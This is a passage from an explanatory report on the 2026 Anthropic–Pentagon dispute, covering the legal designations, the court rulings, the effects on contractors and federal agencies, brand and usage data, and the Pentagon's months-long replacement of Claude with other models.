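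The D.C. Circuit's ruling increased both the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and the uncertainty for contractors, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. If refusing a contract term can make a supplier a security risk, other technology companies that try to limit how the government uses their products could face the same treatment. But the decision did not extend the consequences of a designation, which still apply only to the Pentagon's own contracts.

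Morse predicted in November that the full court would take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The Section 4713 designation remains in force while the request is undecided.

### What three companies could lawfully do

The table shows where three imaginary companies could lawfully use Claude under these rulings. The first is a bank with no government work. The second is a software firm that earns $50 million a year, including $5 million from a single Pentagon contract. The third is a large weapons maker that earns 80% of its revenue from the Pentagon.

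| Date | Bank | Software firm | Weapons maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February: Hegseth's post | Everywhere | Everywhere, though the post says nowhere | Everywhere, though the post says nowhere |
| 4–5 March: letters and removal order | Everywhere | Outside its Pentagon contract | Outside its Pentagon contracts |
| 2 April: Lin's injunction takes effect | Everywhere | No change | No change |
| 27 August: Lin's final ruling | Everywhere | No change | No change |
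| 25 September: D.C. Circuit's decision | Everywhere | No change | No change |

The legal position of all three companies did not change after the first week of March. Lin's rulings removed the Section 3252 designation, but the Section 4713 designation already kept Claude out of the same Pentagon work. Contractors that had built Claude into Pentagon systems had until 1 September to remove it.

Lin's rulings mattered because they removed the threat to Anthropic's non-military business. Hegseth's post would have forced the software firm to give up either Claude or its $5 million contract, but under the designation it could keep both as long as it didn't use Claude for the 10% of its business that came from the Pentagon.

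The same rule is much harsher for the weapons maker, which must keep Claude out of 80% of its business. The company may decide that a separate AI system for the other 20% isn't worth the expense. Engineers move between projects, and a mistake could put a far larger contract at risk. Anthropic could then lose the whole account even though the rule covers only part of it.

Limiting the restrictions to military work sets a clear boundary for a contract, but the boundary is hard to apply when a software firm sells the same program to the Pentagon and to private customers. An engineer who uses Claude to write a feature for the commercial version may also change the version the military receives. Trade associations had already asked whether the Pentagon would reject products that contained code written by Claude. Until the firm has an answer, it can maintain two versions of the program or stop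 using Claude to develop either.

Anthropic's description was most accurate for the bank, which had no legal reason to change anything on any of these dates. The bank would have been more exposed if it had also worked for a civilian agency, because some agencies interpreted the federal ban as covering their contractors. An internal State Department message, for instance, told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub," meaning as a subcontractor.

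### Anthropic's two messages

Amodei's reassurance of 5 March came only four days before Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's measures could cost billions of dollars.

In the two messages, Amodei was explaining what a designation could legally require, while Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was estimating what customers would do if the measures stood and some of them took Hegseth at his word. The lost business that Anthropic reported to the court shows how much further customers can go than the law requires. The financial technology company that halved its contract, for example, seems to have had as much legal freedom as the imaginary bank.

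Amodei was also counting customers, while Rao was counting dollars. Suppose Anthropic had 1,000 business customers. If 950 have no Pentagon work and pay $1 million each, and the other 50 are defense contractors that pay $20 million each, the contractors' share of revenue is:

(50 × $20 million) ÷ (50 × $20 million + 950 × $1 million) = $1,000 million ÷ $1,950 million ≈ 51%

In this example, 95% of customers are unaffected, but more than half of the revenue is at risk if contractors obey Hegseth's post. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check how closely the example matches its actual business, so it shows only that both statements could be true.

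The reassurance was incomplete, though. Anthropic's 27 February list of affected customers covered individuals, commercial customers and Pentagon contractors, but left out the federal agencies that Trump had just ordered to stop using Claude. Amodei's 5 March statement discussed only Section 3252, although Anthropic had received letters under both that law and Section 4713, which covers more Pentagon systems and is the basis for the designation still in force. His conclusion about contractors' other business holds under either law, but customers would have learned little from his statement about the government's other actions against Anthropic.

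Anthropic also had a motive to reassure customers so that they would keep buying, and to stress the danger to judges so that they would act quickly. The more customers it reassured, the weaker its evidence of harm would be. By 9 March, some customers were still pausing and cutting contracts even though Anthropic had twice explained the law to them.

The gap between what the restrictions legally covered and what customers feared they covered therefore reconciles the two messages well for March, when Hegseth's post was still in effect and nobody knew whether the Pentagon would enforce it. It explains large losses later in the year less well, because by September the government had disowned the broad reading, Lin had struck down the post, and the only remaining designation was about as narrow as the one Anthropic had described to its customers.

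Even then, some lawyers recommended more caution than the law required. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company like the weapons maker, dropping them could be cheaper than proving to the Pentagon that no military project had used Claude.

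## The case that the dispute strengthened Anthropic's brand

Within a day of the ban, Claude was the top free iPhone app in the United States, and supporters were chalking messages on the sidewalk outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Some observers concluded that the company had come out ahead, because the publicity and reputation for principle it gained from the dispute would bring in more business than the Pentagon could take away. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* suggested that the $200 million contract "may turn out to be the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley" for years.

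At least one opponent, who had led a coalition letter urging Hegseth to cancel Anthropic's contract, agreed about the publicity. That opponent's Washington Examiner article, *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR*, complained that the company's apparent loss had become "a branding coup."

### Fast Company's coverage

The business magazine Fast Company made the case early, in two opinion columns and a news report, that the dispute helped Anthropic's brand. The first column, *Anthropic is fighting with a big client* (2026), appeared on 20 February, a week before the ban. It argued that the Pentagon's main complaint, that Anthropic was too cautious, matched the image the company was already promoting in its advertising.

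Fast Company's news report *This App Just Shot to #1* (4 March 2026) relied on app store rankings, a Morning Consult survey and growth figures from Anthropic. The magazine found no large boycott of Claude by Trump's supporters, and no sign that OpenAI's own Pentagon deal had hurt OpenAI with consumers.

The report overstated the survey, though, when it said more than half of Americans thought the government had gone too far. ITIF's survey memo, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), puts the share at 47%, against 29% who thought penalizing Anthropic was necessary for national security. The share was 50% among people who knew of the dispute, but 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about it. Morning Consult interviewed respondents on 25 February, two days before the ban, when the government had only threatened to act.

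The second column, Fast Company's *Inside the War between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), came out in mid-March and made the boldest claims. It cited a 295% jump in ChatGPT uninstalls and a 51% jump in Claude downloads as "a measurable transfer of market share." Both numbers are day-over-day changes from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower and don't measure market share.

The columnist also credited public trust for the rise in Anthropic's run-rate revenue, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to almost $20 billion. The column's data were real, but its explanation of them was opinion. About $5 billion of the $11 billion increase came before the ban, since Anthropic had announced a figure of $14 billion on 12 February.

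### The surge in downloads

Claude rose from 124th among free US iPhone apps on 28 January to first on 28 February, according to the Sensor Tower blog post *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Al Manassa reported that it had already reached sixth by 25 February. The ban can't explain the rise to sixth, although gaining a place near the top takes far more downloads than gaining one near the bottom.

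Anthropic had other things in its favor. It upgraded its programming assistant, Claude Code, in November 2025, and The Washington Post's *Anthropic lost the Pentagon but won over America* (2026) described a three-month rise in popularity that began with that upgrade. In February the company ran Super Bowl commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The quarrel with the Pentagon was in the news by mid-February, so it may also have contributed to the rise before the ban.

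The ban still coincided with a sharp acceleration. Lee put the rise in Claude's US downloads at 37% on 27 February and a further 51% the next day:

1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07

Daily downloads therefore doubled in two days. On 2 March Claude passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Similarweb, another analytics firm, told Digiday that 185,510 people downloaded Claude on 1 March and 312,210 downloaded ChatGPT. Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's downloads rose by almost 4% that day, while Sensor Tower estimated that they fell by about the same amount worldwide. Both firms infer downloads from partial data, so small daily changes deserve little weight.

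Anthropic's count of more than a million sign-ups a day suggests a larger surge, but it is the company's own figure and signing up is free. CNN reported that Claude briefly went down for many users on 2 March, which Anthropic blamed on "unprecedented demand."

The evidence that some people paid is better. Sensor Tower estimated that revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 28% on 27 February and 25% the next day. According to TechCrunch's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, Indagari, which tracks consumer spending, found record numbers of people starting to pay for Claude between January and February, mostly for the $20-a-month plan. Anthropic told TechCrunch that paid subscriptions had more than doubled in 2026. The Indagari and Anthropic figures cover longer periods that include the Super Bowl and weeks of enthusiasm for Claude Code, so they can't isolate the effect of the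 ban.

### What the 295% rise in uninstalls means

OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after the ban. Some users called for a boycott, and Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026) presented the reaction as a warning to other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal was "definitely rushed" and that "the optics don't look good," according to Reader Supported News' *Anthropic’s Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off*. OpenAI then added restrictions on surveillance to the contract.

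The most widely repeated measure of this backlash is Sensor Tower's estimate that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February, to nearly four times the previous day's total. Sensor Tower didn't publish that total, so the estimate doesn't show how many people deleted the app.

Suppose 50 million Americans had the app and 50,000 of them deleted it on a normal day. The jump would produce:

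50,000 × 3.95 = 197,500 uninstalls

The additional 147,500 people would be about 0.3% of users. Sensor Tower also estimated that uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March averaged 200% above their level in the previous month. In the same example, that would be an extra 100,000 people a day for four days, or 0.8% of users. If ten times as many people normally deleted the app, the same percentage increase would mean a loss of 8% of users, a serious problem for OpenAI.

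People who delete an app may also keep their account, use the website or reinstall the app a week later. Those who do leave may choose Google's Gemini over Claude. Daily use is a better guide to what OpenAI lost. Lee reported that ChatGPT's daily active users in the US fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% lower than in the previous week, so some of the drop was probably the usual weekend decline.

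A small loss of users for OpenAI could be a large gain for Anthropic. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's audience had switched to Claude, Claude's would have grown by 60%. This may explain why Fast Company reported a surge for Claude but no evident damage to OpenAI.

### Surveys of the public

After the ban, 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. Voters from military families also favored Anthropic, by 44% to 35%, but Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), a poll published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 53% of voters said the government should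 not be able to force AI companies to give the military unrestricted access.

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the most visible companies in America by reputation, is a closer measure of admiration for Anthropic's brand than support for the company in the dispute. In May, Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th, and Anthropic's score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats (Axios, 2026).

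The dispute can explain little of that result. Harris collected the ratings from 13 February to 3 March, according to Axios (2026), so at most five of the 19 days came after the ban was announced. The timing may also explain why the partisan gap was so much smaller than in the Change Research survey, which described the dispute and named Hegseth. According to The Washington Times (2026), Anthropic was in the ranking for the first time, so there is no earlier score for comparison. It had qualified in December, when enough Americans named it among the companies with the best or worst reputations.

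Pulsar, a firm that analyzes online discussion, did compare the companies before and after. It scored how positive the talk about each one was, out of 100, between 20 February and 4 March. Digiday published the scores:

| Company | Before OpenAI's deal | After OpenAI's deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 61.2 | 63.9 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI | 55.5 | 49.3 | −6.2 |
| Anthropic's lead | 5.7 | 14.6 | +8.9 |

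The weekend more than doubled Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this measure of brand image, but about 70% of the change came from OpenAI's decline.

### Support within the industry

Engineers and researchers at Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. Microsoft also filed one. As a major federal contractor, it risked more than the individual employees did, but it also had a $5 billion investment in Anthropic to protect. O'Brien and Toropin quoted critics who called the designation "a category error" because the government was using it to punish an American company for keeping safeguards.

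AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so approval from rivals' staff could be valuable. Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, told The Washington Post that Anthropic "wins the vibe check with talent." *How Anthropic may benefit from its fight with Trump*, by Meyersohn and Gold, quotes an anonymous former xAI engineer as saying the dispute had made Anthropic "look like heroes."

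The hiring figures are weaker evidence that the dispute helped the brand. Meyersohn and Gold reported that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees and that 88% of candidates accepted its offers for technical jobs, but the company's head of recruiting had given those numbers the previous July. They show that Anthropic was already recruiting well before the dispute. The article named one new recruit from OpenAI, the researcher Zoe Hitzig, who had quit over ads in ChatGPT.

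Meyersohn and Gold also compared Anthropic to four law firms that sued over Trump's executive orders against them in 2025. WilmerHale's recruiting director said the firm then received "a surge of candidates" from firms that had made deals with the administration. The comparison makes it plausible that the dispute helped Anthropic hire, but a count of applications or accepted offers since February would be much stronger evidence.

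### Critics of Anthropic's stand

The refusal was a reason to think less of Anthropic for people who agreed with Trump's "radical left" label or with the administration officials who had called the company "woke." A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that "no one elected Dario Amodei" and that the military doesn't let Lockheed decide whom to target. One Republican in the Change Research survey compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer that forbids customers to eat with their right hand.

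Other critics thought Anthropic had received too much credit for restraint. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude was "deeply integrated" into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir tool that combines intelligence for US troops. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* argued that the dispute over two limits distracted people from all the ways the military was already using Claude. Nossel's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* described two versions of Claude, one bound by firm public principles and another that would do nearly anything the Pentagon asked.

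These critics have a point about what consumers knew. Anthropic's two limits still allowed most military uses of Claude, so some new users who believed they were choosing an antiwar company may have been disappointed later. Digiday also pointed out that Anthropic dropped a pledge the week of the ban to pause training more powerful models if it could not guarantee their safety, and that this drew much less public attention.

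Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, accepted that companies "should posture to gain consumer and buyer confidence," but warned the public not to mistake this for acting in the public's interest. They thought Congress should set limits on military AI. Their argument allows that the brand may have gained, since a stand can attract customers whatever its motive.

### How long the gain lasted

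James O'Brien, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted from the start that Anthropic could keep its new status. He told The Washington Post that "there's no loyalty" because people switch AI products far more readily than soft drinks. Quartz later wrote that Claude had "briefly" topped Apple's download chart.

The most direct evidence comes from the polling company YouGov, which asked Americans who had recently used generative AI which tool they preferred. *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) compared February, which was almost entirely before the ban, with July. Claude gained 0.8 percentage points, while Gemini gained 6.8 and ChatGPT lost 5.9, so Google seems to have benefited far more than Anthropic from ChatGPT's decline. Over the six months, Claude ranked fifth with 6.1%, behind Apple's Siri. Among these users, 59.3% had heard of Claude, compared with 94.3%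 for ChatGPT.

The backlash against OpenAI also seems to have faded among young adults. By August, both OpenAI and Claude were among the ten brands gaining favor fastest with Generation Z consumers, according to a YouGov analysis in Search Engine Journal (2026).

Usage and spending grew much more than stated preference. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimate that in 2026 ChatGPT's worldwide share of AI assistant users fell below 50% for the first time. *ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, gives Claude's figures from the same study. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026) gives estimates of mobile spending from AppMagic, another analytics firm.

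| Measure | Period | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred tool of US AI users (YouGov) | February to July | Up 0.8 points | Down 5.9 points |
| Share of AI assistant users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | End of May | 10.3% | 46.4% |
| Monthly users worldwide (Sensor Tower) | Spring 2026 | 245 million | More than 1.1 billion |
| Monthly consumer revenue from mobile apps (AppMagic) | January to July | Up from $7.5 million to $97.2 million | Up 28% to $312.2 million |
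| Monthly app downloads (AppMagic) | July | 16.6 million | 77.8 million |

Estimates of Claude's audience are uncertain. In March TechCrunch had seen figures ranging from 18 million to 30 million consumer users, and the firms that produce them may count users differently. AppMagic's revenue series is more informative because it applies one method throughout. Claude's mobile revenue grew thirteenfold in six months and was still rising in July, when downloads had begun to fall.

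New users were also staying longer. Similarweb found that 45% of new visitors to Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25% earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The report came out in late September, so the latest users it could have followed for six months joined around March. If they were included, at least some of the people who arrived during the dispute stayed. But Anthropic released several new models in the meantime, which may also have helped keep users.

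Goodwill toward the company itself was less secure. By about June the technology writer Siegler thought opinion of Anthropic was "shifting, fast," partly because it had gone from underdog to leader and partly because of its own mistakes. In July it was the only leading AI developer that refused to sign an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as isolated. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document it published before selling shares, that the government's attitude toward it could damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

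### What consumer goodwill is worth to Anthropic

The lost Pentagon agreement was small enough for consumers to replace. AppMagic's figures imply that Claude's monthly mobile revenue rose by $89.7 million between January and July. If the dispute caused only a tenth of that increase, the extra revenue at July's pace would be:

$89.7 million × 10% × 12 ≈ $108 million a year

Before app store fees and the cost of running the model, that is slightly more than the $100 million a year the agreement could have paid on average. A tenth is only an assumption, since nobody has separated the effect of the dispute from the effects of better products and advertising.

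Consumer spending could not so easily have replaced the "multiple billions" that Anthropic's chief financial officer feared losing. The entire increase in mobile revenue comes to about $1.1 billion a year, just over half of even $2 billion. AppMagic doesn't count subscriptions bought on the web, so the full consumer gain was larger, but most of that gain probably had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute.

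Businesses supply more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. The same article quotes Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, as saying Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform." Emarketer expected 5.4% of US internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. Goodwill from the dispute would have had to influence business customers too for Anthropic to benefit as much as admirers claimed.

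Employees who like Claude at home could ask for it at work. YouGov found that 7.1% of office and professional workers preferred Claude, against 1.9% of frontline workers, so its fans are concentrated in jobs where companies buy AI software. A Fast Company columnist thought in March that executives would also care about a supplier's values, and urged them to ask which AI their business "can afford to be associated with." But the financial technology company that halved its contract that month appears to have decided that Anthropic was the riskier association.

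## The end of Anthropic's business with federal agencies

Pentagon officials said they were replacing Claude because a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations can use its product, and because the armed forces should not depend on a single AI company. Only the first reason required dropping Anthropic, since they could have addressed the second by adding other models.

### The Pentagon's reasons

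On 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the ban, Hegseth told officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A senior administration official defended this approach in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that Anthropic's two usage limits left a considerable gray area. The official said the Pentagon could not workably negotiate individual uses with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

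For example, an intelligence analyst might ask Claude to map a foreign network from phone records and find that many of the numbers belong to Americans. The Pentagon and Anthropic would then have to agree on whether this was mass domestic surveillance, possibly during an operation.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. But a commander with minutes to decide has good reason to avoid a system that may require a call to its developer, whatever the developer intended.

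*Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that Hegseth also told Congress he based the designation partly on warnings from senior personnel that limits on Anthropic's products created national security risks. But a restriction can make a product less useful without making its supplier a threat, and the two courts later disagreed about whether the Pentagon had shown more than that the products were less useful.

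In September, Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic," because any company can fall behind its rivals (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His concern about dependence is sensible, but the Pentagon had already signed agreements of equal size with Google, OpenAI and xAI by the end of July 2025. Keeping Claude as one of several models would have given the Pentagon more choice than removing Claude.

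### How much of the $200 million Anthropic lost

The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 when it signed the agreement. Lin's August ruling describes the agreement only as worth "up to $200 million" and doesn't show how much more, if anything, the Pentagon spent before the ban. Anthropic's loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $198 million.

A rough middle estimate assumes that the Pentagon would have spent the whole ceiling at an even pace over two years. The ban came 228 days into the 730-day agreement, which would have left:

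$200 million × (730 − 228) ÷ 730 ≈ $138 million

Spending on prototypes is rarely steady, and the Pentagon was not obliged to spend up to the ceiling. If it had paid only the first $2 million or so, Anthropic lost a chance to earn more but very little existing income.

It isn't clear when the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported in April that the department had terminated them, but in the summer government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic still had its federal contracts. The two statements may refer to different contracts, since Anthropic also sold to civilian agencies.

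Anthropic measured its loss against the whole public-sector market, from which it had expected more than $500 million in recurring revenue in 2026 and billions within five years. How much of that the ban destroyed depends on what both civilian agencies and the Pentagon did.

### Civilian agencies that dropped Claude

Many agencies obeyed Trump's order within hours, and most of the others that Lin discussed followed within a week. The table is based on her August ruling and on PPC Land's *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance*.

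| Agency | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| General Services Administration (GSA) | 27 February | Removed Claude from USAi, a shared AI platform, and from its main list of approved suppliers; ended its government-wide "OneGov" deal |
| Office of Personnel Management | 27 February | Blocked access to Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 28 February | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model |
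| Health and Human Services (HHS) | By 2 March | Announced that it would disable Claude |
| State Department | By 2 March | Told staff to cancel all work with Anthropic; switched its chatbot to OpenAI |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | By 2 March | Announced that it was ending all use |
| Treasury | 2 March | Announced that it was ending all use; removed Claude by the end of the week |
| Veterans Affairs | 3 March | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
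| Homeland Security | Early March | Ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools |
| Commerce | Early March | Removed Anthropic's products from several offices |

NASA cut off at least some access to Claude, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

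The list is long, but many of these users were worth little to Anthropic at the time. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates one price for the whole government, and Anthropic was charging $1 per user to get agencies started. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, cites a GSA count of about 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools through such deals. If all of them had used Claude, Anthropic would have collected:

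3.5 million × $1 = $3.5 million

Agencies also bought Claude in other ways, so this isn't an upper limit on civilian revenue. But it shows that Anthropic had more to lose from being shut out when the cheap introductory deals expired than from losing the deals themselves.

### Agencies that came back after the injunction

After Lin's order of 26 March, GSA withdrew its removal notice and restored Claude to its platforms and list of approved suppliers. The OneGov deal was also available again, and in September Anthropic extended it to the end of October.

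The injunction allowed agencies to use Claude without requiring them to, and some did. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude through the reseller Carahsoft in May and July, and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). HHS was also using Claude again by the fall. It is less clear how many employees returned to it at agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department.

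After the ban, at least one agency, the FDA (part of HHS), began switching its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). This may be the FDA project that Anthropic mentioned in court. An agency that has paid to rebuild a product around another model has little reason to switch back just because a judge has lifted the ban.

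### Seven months of removal at the Pentagon

The Pentagon needed much longer to stop using Claude than the civilian agencies. Trump had given it six months, and the Pentagon's own order set a deadline of 1 September. On 17 March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products US forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine Corps acted sooner. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that one of its colonels said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven, Palantir's intelligence system.

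In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models." But the Pentagon also had to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that used it, and put every replacement through security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, called software changes there "excruciating." She also worried that staff who had learned to catch Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different ones a new model makes.

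On 14 June Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months earlier. The next day the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Up to a third of the workflows therefore still depended on Anthropic's models.

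The Pentagon then missed its September deadline. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the transition was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month. Both this figure and the June one came from officials who had promised to get rid of Claude, and the two may not be comparable, because Michael was discussing classified systems while the June figure covered "AI workflows."

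The BBC reported on 5 October, about five weeks after the deadline, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (cited in 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Several sources told the BBC that military work with Claude, including operations against Iran, had continued until early October (cited in 吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A former defense official told the BBC that such systems "are not plug and play."

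The military relied on Claude in a conflict for seven months after Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk. This makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage. It also supports Michael's complaint about dependence, because a department with a second approved model could have stopped using Claude much sooner.

The delay may have softened the financial blow. If the $150 million a year that Anthropic expected from Pentagon contracts had all stopped at the start of March, it would have lost about $125 million in 2026. If the Pentagon had instead kept paying at the same rate until the start of October, the loss for the year would have been:

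$150 million × 3 ÷ 12 = $37.5 million

The true figure is probably between these two, because the Pentagon moved its work gradually, while contracts that Anthropic only expected to win could disappear at once. In 2027, Anthropic would lose the whole amount.

### Companies that took over the work

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal covering the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use and added its limits on surveillance only after its staff and the public objected.

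If OpenAI's limits only repeat what the law already forbids, they are compatible with "all lawful uses," but if they go further, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something it had refused to accept from Anthropic. Amodei took the first view in a memo to employees that leaked in March, dismissing OpenAI's protections as "safety theater." He may have been biased, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

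The Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic, which had been its sole supplier, with more than one company. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it had added government versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, where Anthropic had hoped to offer Claude.

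Michael said the transition had "been great." He said troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the break with Anthropic, so he was unlikely to say otherwise in public. One anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government computers could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed this on the restrictions of GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

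The new suppliers now have much of the protection against being replaced that Claude once had, because troops are learning how their models behave and software developers are building tools around them. Even if Anthropic won in court and Hegseth changed his mind, the company would have to compete with these suppliers to win back each use.

### A thaw outside the Pentagon

Relations with the rest of the administration began to improve in April, largely because of a new model. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it offered for defensive cybersecurity work after briefing officials at several agencies. On 17 April Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to press reports that Lin cited, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using Mythos around the same time.

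The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department was adopting one Anthropic model while removing another. The adoption probably added little to Anthropic's sales, since the company told the court it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers." But it weakened the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to work with, and Lin used it against the government in August.

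In early June, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, according to *Anthropic-White House tensions ease, but AI firm still labeled a security ‘risk’* (Sunil, 2026). Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said in the same article that it is "a major problem" for any company when the government signals that it wants nothing more to do with that company.

The improvement elsewhere was also fragile. On 12 June Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. This was a separate dispute over whether users could bypass the models' security restrictions. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later, after the two sides agreed on safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

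By September the head of that department, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was Anthropic's most prominent defender in the cabinet. On 2 September, just after appearing on stage with one of Anthropic's founders, he said the company and the government were "in tune together." He also told Axios "we trust Anthropic," as quoted in Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Michael replied on X the next day that Anthropic "is still a designated supply chain risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industry.

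Michael was right about the law, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force. Lutnick was describing a political relationship, which had no effect on the designation. Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that such contradictions were costly in themselves, since other companies might avoid Anthropic "for fear of becoming the administration's next target."

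### New civilian deals in October

Civilian purchasing officials do not seem to have shared that fear. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, and within five weeks two civilian agencies had taken steps to keep buying Claude.

HHS announced on 19 October that it would give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, because only Anthropic could continue the department's existing use of Claude. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that this was questionable. She said the notice described fairly ordinary chatbot services, and that HHS seemed to be admitting it had become dependent on one supplier. The Pentagon had cited the same kind of dependence as a reason to leave Anthropic.

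On 27 October, eight months after Trump wrote that the government would "not do business with them again," GSA announced a larger OneGov agreement with Anthropic. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports that agencies get 40% off with no minimum purchase, but now pay for the amount of text Claude processes, measured in tokens.

The change could make civilian customers worth far more than they were when the ban began. An agency with 1,000 users paid $1,000 under the old offer. If each of them now used $50 worth of tokens a month at the normal price, the agency would pay:

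1,000 × $50 × 12 × 60% = $360,000 a year

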